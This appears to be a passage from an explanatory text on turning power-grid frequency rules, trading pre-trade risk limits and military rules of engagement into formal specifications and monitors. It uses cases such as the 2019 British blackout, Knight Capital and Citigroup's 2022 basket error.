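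A plain STL formula can limit how long each excursion lasts but not their combined length, because STL takes minimums and maximums and never adds. With sampled data, a clumsy workaround is to forbid any trace that has one more out-of-range reading than the limit allows, using a nested "eventually" operator for each reading. The regulation calls for at least one reading a second, so 15,000 minutes is at least 900,000 readings, and the formula would need at least 900,001 nested operators. The workaround fails in continuous time, because even a very short excursion contains infinitely many moments.

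Counting logics add the missing operator. In the duration calculus, for example, a predicate has the value 1 while it is true and 0 while it is false, and the author can integrate it over time:

```
∫ over the year of [ |f − 50| > 0.2 ] dt   ≤   15,000 min
```

The 15,000-minute limit is still a safety property, since no later reading can undo a total that has passed it. A monitor only needs to keep a running total, and the natural margin is the number of minutes left rather than a distance in hertz. The limit is harder to enforce with a blocking filter because no single action uses up the allowance, so someone has to decide how much of it the operator may use in January.

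The total also doesn't limit how long each deviation lasts or how far the frequency deviates. An operator could spend 41 minutes outside the range every day, or stay outside it for more than ten days in a row, and a frequency of 49.79 Hz uses up the allowance as fast as one of 48 Hz. A companion target for Britain is looser still, allowing 1 percent of the year's time intervals, about 88 hours, to fall outside a range of at least ±500 mHz. Such targets therefore need to be combined with limits on the size and duration of deviations.

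These values are less strict in law than in the formula. Under the European Commission's text, operators must "endeavour to comply" with them and check the yearly total at least annually. If the total exceeds the allowance, they must analyse whether the problem will continue and develop measures to meet the target in future. They may also propose a different allowance, based on at least a year of frequency records and a public consultation.

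The allowance matters in practice. In slides from June 2026, Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO, 2026), which runs the grid, reported a growing number of unexpected power movements that push frequency outside 49.8 to 50.2 Hz. NESO responded by buying 200 to 400 MW more fast reserve.

Probabilistic logics offer another way to write such a limit, by attaching a probability to a formula:

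```
P( |f − 50| ≤ 0.2 at a randomly chosen moment )  ≥  0.971
```

Engineers can use the integral to test one recorded year, but they need a model to evaluate this formula, which describes how the grid tends to behave. The two can give different results, since a grid exactly at the probability limit would exceed its 15,000 minutes roughly every other year.

Probabilities are more useful than counts for rare events. NESO's British policy, for instance, is based on an estimate that frequency will drop below 49.2 Hz once in 23 years. A count over one year is very weak evidence for or against that estimate, because a grid with twice the risk would still have no such drop in about 92 percent of years.

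### A duty about faults that have not happened

Britain's Security and Quality of Supply Standard (the Standard) specifies which faults NESO must ensure the grid can withstand. The energy regulator, Ofgem, commissioned Keith Bell, a professor of power systems at the University of Strathclyde, to review how NESO applies the frequency rules. His *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraphs from version 2.10 of the Standard.

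Paragraph 5.1 lists secured events such as the loss of a single transmission circuit, a single generating unit, or the largest flow of power into or out of the network. Paragraph 5.3 adds the loss of an overhead line that carries two circuits, and the loss of a section of busbar, the conductor that joins circuits inside a substation. After any of these events there must be no "unacceptable frequency conditions". The Standard allows more damage from the rarer events in other respects (up to 1,500 MW of lost supply capacity under 5.3), but the frequency requirement is the same.

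Write S for the set of secured events and L for the limits. The duty is then:

```
at every moment t, for every event e in S:
    the trace that would follow e, starting from the state at t, satisfies L
```

Checking an STL formula against the trace that occurred does not show whether NESO has met this duty, because the duty concerns the traces that would follow each event in S. If NESO runs short of reserve for an hour and no power station fails, the frequency stays close to 50 Hz, but NESO has still broken the duty for the whole hour. If a fault outside S pushes the frequency to 48.9 Hz, the trace violates L, but NESO may have done everything the duty requires. A monitor for this requirement must therefore start from the current state of the grid, simulate each event in S, and test every simulated trace against L.

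The verdict depends on the simulation, and Bell notes that the Standard generally leaves the choice of equations, software and parameters to good engineering practice. NESO's risk analysis uses a model that assumes one frequency for the whole country. After a real fault, the frequency differs from place to place, and protective relays respond to the local value, so some may disconnect equipment that stays connected in the model. Bell considers the simplification reasonable if NESO chooses its parameters cautiously.

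The analysis also assumes the frequency is 49.85 Hz when the fault occurs. NESO told Bell that the actual frequency was above that level for 99.4 percent of the time between January and November 2025. In the other 0.6 percent, the same fault could take the frequency lower than the simulation predicts.

### Which events belong in the set

Paragraphs 5.1 and 5.3 seem to settle S. But paragraph 5.8 requires NESO to use the latest approved Frequency Risk and Control Report (the risk report), which NESO writes and Ofgem approves, to determine the events for which unacceptable frequency conditions must not occur. Bell asks whether this adds to the earlier paragraphs or replaces them:

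```
adds:       S = events in 5.1, in 5.3 or in the risk report
replaces:   S = events in the risk report only
```

Under paragraph 5.11, exceptions to 5.1 and 5.3 "may be required" on the basis of the risk report, so a reader has to check that report to find out whether they are.

The 2025 risk report sorts losses by how they arise. A "BMU-only" event is the loss of one balancing mechanism unit, typically a power station, without a network fault. A "BMU+VS" event starts with a network fault that disconnects a power station and can also trigger vector-shift relays, which disconnect small local generators when the voltage waveform jumps. The report recommends keeping frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after all BMU-only events. It also recommends that NESO "not apply additional controls to secure all BMU+VS and simultaneous events".

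Bell concludes that the lists in 5.1 and 5.3 still apply, because the risk report does not explicitly say that NESO should leave those events unsecured. The two conflict in at least one case. A short circuit on a double-circuit line that serves a large power station is a secured event under 5.3, but NESO's team told Bell that they would class it as BMU+VS, for which the risk report requires no additional controls. The fault is therefore in S under 5.3 but possibly not under the risk report.

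The word "all" is also ambiguous. "Not secure all" may mean that none of these events gets extra protection, or that some may not get it. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), which approved the policy that May, supports the second reading, since it describes extra reserve that could cover a subset of the BMU+VS and simultaneous events. The decision does not list the subset, so a programmer entering S into a monitor would still have to guess.

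"Simultaneous event" has the same problem. Bell's review contains three possible tests:

- NESO's methodology describes two units that disconnect at the same instant.
- To estimate how often this happens, NESO's team counted cases in six years of data where two or more units tripped within ten minutes of each other.
- The practical concern is that a second loss may come before the operator has had time to secure the grid again after the first.

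Two power stations that fail eight minutes apart count as simultaneous under the second test but not the first. Under the third, the answer depends on how fast the control room works that day. Bell adds that many near-simultaneous losses may share a cause, such as one short circuit that several generators fail to withstand. If so, two events in NESO's data may be the consequences of a single secured event.

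### "Infrequent" and "tolerable"

The limits in L are open as well. The Standard defines a steady frequency outside 49.5 to 50.5 Hz as unacceptable. For a temporary excursion beyond those limits, it requires an interval that "ought to reasonably be considered as infrequent", and a duration and size that "ought to reasonably be considered as tolerable". Translated as far as they will go, these words give a template with blanks:

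```
at most N excursions in any period of length T
each excursion lasts no longer than D
during each excursion, f stays between f_low and f_high
```

The first line is a count, and the other two are ordinary STL. The Standard leaves the blanks to be filled in by the risk report, and Bell finds that the report does not clearly fill them. This may be slightly harsh about the size of deviations, since he writes elsewhere in the review that the report gives clarity on acceptable deviations, and its range of 49.2 to 50.5 Hz could serve as f_low and f_high. But no comparable values are available for N, T or D. The main report never explicitly mentions the three levels of low-frequency impact and one level of high-frequency impact defined in the accompanying methodology.

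Version 1.0 of the British standard, introduced in 2005, set D at 60 seconds. It classed an excursion as unacceptable if the frequency did not return to 49.5 to 50.5 Hz within that time. Later editors replaced this limit with a test that a computer could not run. Version 1.0 already used "infrequent" without a number.

The newer wording is defensible because the grid's response to a loss changes as batteries replace conventional generators, and a number is easier to revise in a periodic report than in the Standard itself. But this works only if each new report contains the number.

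### Is there a one-minute deadline?

The sources appear to disagree on whether frequency must return to 49.5 Hz within 60 seconds. Bell finds no explicit requirement for this in the proposed policy. He finds the deadline in a description of operational practice, but that document has no date, owner or author. When Ofgem approved the policy four months later, it referred to "the statutory requirement of recovering frequency to 49.5 Hz within 1 minute". The EU regulation that Britain retained lists a recovery time of one minute and a recovery range of ±500 mHz.

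These statements are compatible, because they concern different texts. Bell was reading the Standard together with the risk report, and the deadline is absent from both. Ofgem does not name the statute it has in mind, but the retained regulation is the likely candidate. The difficulty is that the two texts produce different specifications. If no second loss follows, they are:

```
risk report and Standard:
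  G ( loss → ( G[0, 60 min] (49.2 ≤ f ≤ 50.5)  and  F G (49.5 ≤ f ≤ 50.5) ) )

with the one-minute deadline:
  G ( loss → ( G[0, 60 min] (49.2 ≤ f ≤ 50.5)  and  G[60 s, 60 min] (49.5 ≤ f ≤ 50.5) ) )
```

In the first formula, "F G" means that the frequency eventually enters the band and stays there. This is the closest translation of the Standard's steady-frequency rule, which sets no time limit. It is a liveness property, so a monitor could never report a violation of that clause, however long the grid took to recover.

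If a power station fails and the frequency falls to 49.3 Hz, stays there for three minutes and then returns to 49.9 Hz for good, the trace satisfies the first formula, with 0.1 Hz to spare above the lower limit. It violates the second by 0.2 Hz because the frequency is still at 49.3 Hz after one minute. An engineer who coded only the policy would therefore build a weaker monitor than Ofgem's decision assumes.

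The second formula is stricter than the regulation. The European Commission defines the recovery time as the "maximum expected time" after a loss no larger than the reference incident, which is the largest sudden imbalance that operators plan their reserves for. The deadline does not apply to larger losses, and the duty to "endeavour to comply" covers it too. The regulation also requires operators to count how many times each month the frequency failed to recover in time, which implies that some failures are expected.

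### The power cut of 9 August 2019

The British blackout of 9 August 2019 shows how much depends on these choices. Lightning caused a short circuit on an overhead line, and the voltage dipped. Two large power stations failed to keep running through the dip, and protective relays disconnected many small generators. Bell reports that the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, the level at which relays begin to disconnect customers automatically to save the rest of the grid. About 1.1 million customers lost power, according to the operator's final technical report, as described in Stoker's *UK battery storage firms eye post-blackout opportunities*. The operator had about 1 GW of flexible reserve, including 475 MW of batteries.

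The table applies current wording to that event. The official inquiries had to use the rules of the time, which did not yet include a risk report.

| Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Frequency always within 49.5 to 50.5 Hz | Violated by 0.7 Hz |
| Frequency never below 49.2 Hz | Violated by 0.4 Hz |
| At most 15,000 minutes a year outside 49.8 to 50.2 Hz | Barely affected: ten minutes would use less than a thousandth of the allowance |
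| Duty on secured events, with S from 5.1 and 5.3 | Probably broken: the fault was on a single circuit |
| Duty on secured events, with S from the risk report only | Probably not broken: a network fault took out two units and many small generators |
| Excursions "infrequent" and "tolerable" | No verdict without numbers |

The two readings of S give opposite answers to the main question for an inquiry, whether the operator did what it was supposed to do. Much of the difference comes from an assumption. Bell observes that the risk report's approach in effect assumes that every power station rides through low voltage as the grid's technical rules require. The duty then has the form "if the power stations comply, the limits hold". When two of them don't comply, the operator satisfies this duty whatever the frequency does, and responsibility moves to the stations' owners.

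That may be a fair division of responsibility, but the Standard should state it. Overall, Bell judges the rules too unclear for an inquiry to reach firm conclusions about what the operator should have done.

### The heatwave of June 2026

The frequency made the failure obvious in 2019, but not in the heatwave of June 2026. NESO's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)* gives a lowest reading of 49.66 Hz and a highest of 50.23 Hz, from data recorded every second. The frequency therefore stayed within the statutory band of 49.5 to 50.5 Hz with at least 0.16 Hz to spare, but it left the range of 49.8 to 50.2 Hz, which used up part of the yearly allowance.

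Internal documents suggest that the grid did less well on the duty covering secured events. Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026), a critical post on an energy consultant's blog, relays reporting by *The Times* on two of them. One recorded that power flows exceeded five separate transmission constraints on 23 June, the largest by 700 MW. The other stated that "system security was compromised". NESO confirmed that the documents were genuine but described them as preliminary. Operators usually set such constraints so that the loss of one line does not overload the others. If the documents are right, the grid stayed inside its frequency band but was unprepared for some of the faults it was required to withstand. The lowest reading was also 0.19 Hz below the starting frequency used in NESO's simulations, so a large loss at that moment would have begun from a lower frequency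 than the simulations cover.

The terms of Ofgem's *Regulatory review of the operation and management of the electricity system* cover possible breaches of the Standard, the risk report and the retained regulation, and whether the control room's records are sufficient to identify them. Investigators can check the frequency band from the frequency trace alone, but to check the duty on secured events they must simulate the faults that did not occur, which requires the state of the whole network at the time. Some of this data may be missing. Turver's *NESO is Playing With Fire*, a blog post hostile to NESO's account, reports that a separate inquiry by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland found no voltage or stability logs for that week and could not establish why.

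The same inquiry found no evidence of improper influence on the control room's decisions, according to UA.News' *Inquiry finds cultural and control problems at Britain’s Neso*, which relays *The Guardian*. Turver also quotes the energy minister, Michael Shanks, as saying Ofgem's report showed demand "was met throughout the summer". That describes the trace that occurred, but doesn't establish whether the grid could have withstood the next secured event. Ofgem has until 31 March 2027 to publish its findings on whether cultural problems at NESO affected the safety of the system.

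## Trading risk limits as checks on each order

Orders reach the market through the broker's own computers, so a program can test each one and block it before it takes effect. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain require such pre-trade checks. Whether the checks also keep the firm's total risk within its limit depends on how the firm writes them. Erroneous orders showed this at Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012, and at Citigroup's London trading arm, which lost $48 million in 2022.

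### From a limit on exposure to a check on an order

Suppose a firm may never have more than $1 million at risk in one stock. If E is its exposure and L the limit, the requirement is a safety property of the firm's state:

```
G ( E ≤ L )
```

A blocking filter can only accept or refuse orders. It cannot change the state directly, so it needs a rule about actions, such as "refuse any order that could take exposure above L". Whether that rule enforces the limit depends on how the firm defines exposure.

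Let q be the number of shares the firm holds. A negative q means a short position: the firm has sold borrowed shares and must buy them back later. Some of its orders are open, which means they have reached the market but have not yet traded. Let B be the number of shares in open buy orders and S the number in open sell orders. The firm does not control which of them trade. If all the buy orders trade and none of the sell orders do, it will hold q + B shares. In the opposite case it will hold q − S. At a price of p, its worst-case exposure is:

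```
E  =  p × max( q + B,  S − q )
```

The filter recalculates E with the new order included and accepts the order only if the result is at most L.

Suppose the firm holds 4,000 shares of a stock priced at $100 and has open orders to buy 3,000 more. Its exposure is $700,000. An order to buy another 3,500 would raise this to $1.05 million, which is above the limit, so the filter refuses it. If the calculation left out open orders, the result would be $750,000 and the filter would accept the order. All the orders could then trade, leaving the firm with 10,500 shares, and it would be too late to refuse any of the orders.

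If the price stays fixed, the check enforces the limit. Suppose E starts at or below L. The check accepts an order only if E would remain at or below L. When a buy order trades, shares move from B to q, so q + B stays the same and S − q falls. When a sell order trades, S − q stays the same and q + B falls. A cancellation only lowers B or S. Trades and cancellations therefore never raise E, and accepted orders never raise it above L, so E stays within the limit.

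The argument assumes that every order passes through the filter, that the filter handles one order at a time, and that positions change only through these orders. The filter must keep counting a cancelled order until the exchange confirms the cancellation, because the order may still trade before then.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced the same choice of definition when it adopted its market access rule. One commenter wanted limits to count only executed trades. The SEC rejected this in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) because rapid order entry can quickly build up exposure. But it allowed firms to discount open orders using a model of how likely they are to be executed, since some strategies execute only a small share of the orders they send.

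Counting open orders at a discount removes the guarantee that a firm will stay within its limit. If the firm counts them at 10 percent of their value, $10 million of buy orders fits within a $1 million limit, and a sudden fall in the price could fill all of them. The SEC expects firms that use models to discount open orders to monitor the models' accuracy.

### Orders that pass alone and fail together

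Many firms also limit the size of each order. Suppose the limit is $2 million per order and the firm wants no more than $10 million of total exposure. A trader submits a basket, a group of orders sent together, with twelve purchases of $1.5 million each. Every order passes the size check, but the basket totals $18 million. A limit of m per order only keeps the total of N orders to at most N × m.

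A running total would accept the first six orders, which add up to $9 million, and refuse the other six. That keeps the firm within its limit, but if the basket contains purchases and sales that offset each other, accepting only some of them can create a risk that the whole basket did not have.

Something similar happened at Citigroup's London trading arm in May 2018, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and large investment firms. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares from another bank, which required a purchase and a sale of the same size at the closing price. Both orders exceeded the exchange's limit of €20 million per order, so the exchange rejected them. Citigroup's staff noticed only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, just before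 the closing auction ended. The second part missed the auction, and nobody resubmitted the sale order. The lone purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The exchange's size check worked as written, but there was no condition requiring that either both orders go to the market or neither does. A check on single orders cannot express this condition, so the filter has to treat the pair as one action.

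### Several gateways at once

Large firms send orders to exchanges through several computers called gateways. Suppose exposure stands at $700,000 against the $1 million limit, and two gateways each receive a $200,000 purchase at the same moment. Each gateway calculates that its order would bring exposure to $900,000 and accepts it, so exposure rises to $1.1 million. The formula was right, but each gateway applied it to an outdated exposure figure that left out the other's order.

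A central counter that processes one order at a time solves the problem, but every order has to wait for it. Alternatively, the firm can divide the limit among venues. The SEC gives the example of a customer with a $1 million credit limit and access to five venues. The broker may set a limit of $200,000 at each, but it may not raise one venue's limit to use credit left over at another. The total then stays within $1 million without communication between venues. However, a $250,000 order fails even if the customer has no other orders.

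### When the price moves, and when the check blocks the cure

A price change can break the limit without any new order. Suppose the firm is short 10,000 shares at $95, an exposure of $950,000. If the price rises to $105, exposure grows to $1.05 million, which exceeds the $1 million limit, and there is no order for the filter to refuse. An order check alone therefore cannot enforce a limit on the market value of a position, but the firm can leave headroom. If it assumes that the price will not rise by more than 20 percent before it can react, it should accept orders only up to an exposure of about $833,000, which keeps the position within the limit as long as the assumption holds.

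The firm is now losing money on its short position and tries to buy back 2,000 shares. The filter recalculates E with the purchase included. Because the purchase might not trade, the worst case is still a short position of 10,000 shares, worth $1.05 million, so the filter rejects the order. It would reject an order to buy back all 10,000 for the same reason, so the firm can't reduce the risk that the check is meant to limit.

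The repair is to add an exception for orders that can only shrink a position:

```
accept an order for n shares if
       E, with the order included, is at most L
   or  it is a purchase and  q + B + n ≤ 0
   or  it is a sale and      S + n − q ≤ 0
```

The purchase of 2,000 shares passes the second line because −10,000 + 0 + 2,000 is below zero. A purchase of 20,000 shares fails every line because it could turn the short position into an equally large long position. An order that passes under the exception never raises E, so a firm above its limit can reduce its position but cannot enlarge or reverse it.

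This works for a single stock. If the firm holds shares and sells index futures to protect itself against a falling market, the sale adds to the gross value of its positions while lowering its risk. To account for the lower risk, the filter needs a model of how the two prices move together, and the model may be wrong.

The same conflict arises with limits on message traffic. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry trade body FIA, recommends that a limit on message rates never reject a cancellation. It also notes that a kill switch, which shuts down a participant's trading, may still let through orders that reduce risk.

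### What Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 require

Two legal texts set out the checks that firms must run. The SEC's market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers brokers and dealers with access to US exchanges and similar venues. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm, and Britain kept it after leaving the EU. Article 15 of RTS 6 lists the pre-trade controls.

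| Subject | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure | Reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the firm | Block or cancel orders that risk compromising the firm's own risk thresholds |
| Price | Reject orders beyond appropriate price parameters | Block or cancel orders outside a price collar, singly and over a period |
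| Size | Reject orders beyond appropriate size parameters | Stop orders of uncommonly large value or volume |
| Repetition | Reject orders that indicate duplication | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it |
| Messages | No specific limit | Prevent an excessive number of submissions, changes and cancellations |
| Override | No specific procedure | Allow a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after verification by risk managers and authorisation by a designated person |

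The separate price and size checks catch different mistakes. The SEC describes a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 but types 2 shares at $2,000.00. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value cannot distinguish them, but comparing the order's price with the current market price catches the error.

Article 15 also requires firms to include every order they send in these calculations immediately, which rules out waiting for the trade. With the override procedure, its logical form is:

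```
G ( order sent  →  ( order within limits  or  override authorised ) )
```

A programmer can code this structure directly, but neither text gives the numbers, so each firm has to replace "appropriate" and "uncommonly large" with its own thresholds. The American rule also applies to a firm's controls rather than its individual orders. It requires controls "reasonably designed" to prevent bad orders, so one erroneous order does not prove a violation, and a firm can violate the rule even when nothing goes wrong.

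The SEC and FIA disagree about how much a pre-trade check can cover. FIA agrees that a limit on a trader's position during the day should count open orders, but it describes such a limit as a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading. It says that credit limits belong after the trade, because a customer may use several trading systems and several brokers, so nobody has an accurate figure for q when an order arrives. The SEC nonetheless requires credit thresholds before the trade. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the pre-trade limit covers only orders that go through one broker. The broker can check that limit, but the check is little evidence that the customer can pay for everything it has bought elsewhere.

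### The limits an exchange offers

Exchanges provide their own limits as a second layer. CME Group's *Pre-Trade Risk Management* lists limits in money, numbers of contracts, and measures of sensitivity, such as how much a bond position loses when interest rates move. The risk specification that Cboe (2026) published in June for its US stock exchanges is more exact and gives a formula for each of four limits.

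Suppose a firm has bought $3 million of a stock and has open orders to sell all of it at the same price. The table shows how much of each limit the firm has used before and after the sales go through.

| Limit | What it adds up | Before the sales | After the sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gross notional | Executed purchases plus executed sales | $3m | $6m |
| Absolute net notional | Executed purchases minus executed sales, ignoring the sign | $3m | $0 |
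| Aggregated gross credit | All executed and open orders | $6m | $6m |
| Aggregated net credit | Executed and open purchases minus executed and open sales, ignoring the sign | $0 | $0 |
| Worst-case exposure E, for comparison | Formula given earlier | $3m | $0 |

None of the four matches E in general. The gross limits measure how much the firm has traded, so closing a position can use up more of the limit. Aggregated net credit counts open purchases and sales but assumes they will all execute. In the example it is zero, although the firm owns $3 million of stock that it may fail to sell. Absolute net notional matches E here, but only because the firm has no open purchases. Several limits can apply at once, and a cautious firm would combine them.

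Market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, need a separate check. An unexecuted market order adds nothing to any of the four totals. Once it starts to trade, Cboe lets it finish against all the orders it matches, even if it breaches a limit partway through. One very large market order can therefore far exceed every limit, and only a check on the size of the order itself would stop it.

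At Cboe, a central process monitors activity on all the matching units, the computers that pair buyers with sellers. When a participant's total reaches its limit, the process instructs every unit to reject new orders from that participant and, by default, to cancel open ones. Cboe describes the limits as "best efforts" and expects the message to reach all units in under a millisecond in normal conditions. The mechanism limits how long a breach can grow, but it does not refuse the order that causes the breach. Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to refuse that order.

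After a breach, the participant cannot reset the total. Before the participant can trade again, it or its clearing firm (the firm that settles its trades) has to raise the limit above the current exposure. The specification makes no exception for orders that would reduce the participant's position, so the participant cannot place even those until the limit is raised.

A firm can also delete some of its limits without realizing it. If it uploads a file that changes only some of its limits, Cboe's system deletes the rest. FIA recommends a safer default for order sizes, under which a system accepts no orders for an instrument until someone has set a limit for it.

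FIA says its practices apply to artificial intelligence as well as to older trading software. The claim is plausible for an exposure check, which uses only the order, the position and the open orders, whatever produced them. It is less convincing for size limits, which firms designed largely to catch typing errors. A trading agent built on a language model could send thousands of small orders that are each within the size limit, as Knight Capital's conventional software did.

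### Knight Capital, 2012

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how an order router at Knight, a large American broker, failed on 1 August 2012. The router received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split them into smaller child orders for the market. In the preceding days, Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched that function on.

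When 212 small customer orders arrived at the eighth server with the flag set, the old function began sending child orders and did not stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and was short another $3.15 billion.

The property that would have stopped this concerns each parent order:

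```
G ( for every parent order:
      shares already traded + shares in open child orders  ≤  size of the parent order )
```

Knight had once used a very similar check. The old function originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest the function. On the day, another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

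A limit on total exposure would also have ended the episode quickly. Knight held the unwanted positions in an account with a gross limit of $2 million, but had not connected that limit to order entry. If the positions built up evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Other limits at Knight covered some trading groups but did not count open orders. Knight's main risk monitor displayed positions after the trades, did not show the limits next to them, and depended on someone noticing a problem.

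Other kinds of checks would have missed the problem. The average trade was about 100 shares, so nearly every order would have passed a size limit. A limit on net exposure across all stocks would have counted only about $350 million at the end, because the purchases and short sales largely offset each other. Knight's price control did not apply to these orders, since they had arrived before the market opened.

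The position of the checks mattered as much as their content. Knight had several controls upstream of the router, but only 212 ordinary orders passed through them. The router then created millions of bad orders, with no adequate check between it and the market. A filter has to come after the last component that can create or change an order. The SEC found that Knight had violated Rule 15c3-5 partly because it lacked an adequate check at that point.

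Knight also lacked a procedure for disconnecting the router. Its staff tried to fix the fault while trading continued. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, so those servers ran the old function too.

### Citigroup's London basket, 2022

Citigroup had more checks than Knight, and several of them worked. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. On 2 May 2022, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit cost $7,684.40, so the order system built a basket of 349 stock orders worth about $444 billion.

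The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The price feed for that field was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million. The system then displayed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. A trader can override most of these warnings, called soft blocks, but not the others, called hard blocks.

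| Check in the order system | Threshold | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each stock order | $2 billion | Hard | With the share limit, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Shares in each stock order | 200 million | Hard | Counted in the row above |
| Value of each stock order | $50 million | Soft | Trader overrode it |
| Each order against the stock's average daily trading | 30% | Soft | Trader overrode it |
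| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Soft | Gave no figure, for lack of market data; trader overrode it |
| Value of the whole basket | $4 billion | Hard | Existed only in New York |

The remaining 291 orders, worth about $196 billion, went to the trading algorithm. They averaged roughly $670 million each, well below the hard limit of $2 billion per order. A basket of 349 orders could have totaled up to $698 billion without any order exceeding that limit.

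The property that would have stopped the error is a hard limit on the basket:

```
accept a basket only if the total value of its orders is at most $4 billion
```

Citigroup's New York desk had used this check, a hard limit on basket value, since May 2013, but the firm had never installed it in London, where the system had a soft limit instead. The FCA concludes that the hard limit would have cancelled every order. That seems right, provided the hard limit also rejects a basket whose value it cannot calculate, because the missing data left London's soft limit with no value to check that morning.

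The algorithm spread its sales over the day, and automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders, so only $1.4 billion of shares were sold. An index of European shares still fell by just over 4 percent within five minutes. One of the automatic controls suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

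Monitoring did not help. The team on duty received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them. Another team's system filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the basket. The PRA adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but never tested how an order passes from one to the next.

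The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in total. Citigroup installed the $4 billion basket limit in London within two weeks and cut the limit per order to $250 million. Under the lower limit alone, a basket of 349 orders could still total about $87 billion.

### Formal models of trading venues

Most published formal work on trading covers the rules by which a venue matches buyers with sellers, not risk limits. *Formalization of Automated Trading Systems in a Concurrent Linear Framework*, by Cervesato, Khan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2019), expresses such rules in a logic in which each step uses up some facts about the market and produces others. For example, an incoming buy order and the matching sell order disappear, and any unfilled remainder takes their place. The model covers orders with a price limit, market orders and cancellations, and a computer can run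 it.

They then outlined proofs of two properties. The first is that the highest price any waiting buyer offers (the bid) is always below the lowest price any waiting seller asks (the ask). The second is that every trade takes place at the bid or the ask. They point out that the first is a property of states and the second a property of the transitions between states. Likewise, an exposure limit applies to states and an order check applies to transitions.

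The proof about bid and ask shows that no matching rule can break the property. A new buy order waits in the market only if its price is below the lowest ask, so the bid stays below the ask. A trade or cancellation removes a waiting order, which cannot narrow the gap. The argument has the same structure as the one for exposure. The bid and ask proof was done on paper because the logic could not yet express statements about all of its own reachable states.

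*Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) describes a study of a dark pool (a private trading venue that does not display its orders) run by the Swiss bank UBS. The SEC had fined UBS $14 million over unfairness in the venue's design. The company Imandra analysed the design with its commercial reasoning software and found further problems.

In Imandra's method, engineers write an executable model of the venue from the description that its operator files with regulators. They then state verification goals, which are precise properties taken from regulations such as MiFID II, the European law that RTS 6 supplements, and Reg ATS-N, the American disclosure rules for private venues. The software either proves a goal or produces a counterexample, a specific case in which the goal fails. Engineers also generate tests from the verified model and run them on the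 production system. These tests can catch software that behaves differently from the model, as Knight's eighth server differed from the other seven.

Passmore's slides name the regulations but do not list the individual goals or the problems found at UBS, so they do not show how much of the law the goals cover. A proof of fair matching also would not protect a participant from its own orders. An order in the Carnegie Mellon model has a type, a side, a price, an identifier and a quantity, but no owner. Stating an exposure limit in the model would first require adding an owner to each order and keeping a running total for each participant.

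## Rules of engagement as permissions, prohibitions and exceptions

Rules of engagement are directives from a military authority on when and how its troops may use force. They are harder to formalise than a power grid's frequency limit or a check on trading orders. Many are permissions, which a soldier is free not to use, and most have exceptions. Some also depend on conditions that no sensor can measure, such as whether force is "proportionate".

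### How a handbook arranges the rules

Armed forces usually classify the rules of engagement for real operations, so the best public models are handbooks for training and drafting. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew et al., 2009) is one that any country can use, and the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is another.

Rules of engagement can narrow what the law of armed conflict allows but cannot widen it. A government may, for example, accept less harm to civilians than the law permits. The two principles of that law that matter most here are distinction, which requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, and proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

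"Proportional" has another meaning in self-defence, where it limits the nature, duration and scope of force to what the defence requires. Cole and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two meanings. A programmer would need a predicate for each, because a shot can use no more force than self-defence requires and still endanger many bystanders.

The handbook sorts its measures into numbered groups, with spare numbers for rules that nobody has thought of yet. These are some of them:

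| Group | Subject | Examples of numbered series |
|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | Defence of self and others | 10 individual self-defence, 11 unit self-defence |
| 20–29 | Mission accomplishment | 23 warning shots, 24 disabling fire |
| 30–39 | Targeting in armed conflict | 30 engagement of military objectives, 31 identification of targets |
| 50–59 | Geographic positioning | 50 cross-border incursions, 57 zones |
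| 130–139 | Information operations | 131 computer network operations |

Each series lists prohibitions, restrictions and permissions from which the drafters of a mission's rules choose. Some of these are inconsistent with each other. The word "SPECIFY" marks a detail that the drafters must fill in, such as a range, a weapon type or a nationality. A measure can also be "retained", which means nobody may use it until a named commander approves it for a single case, a period, an area or a mission.

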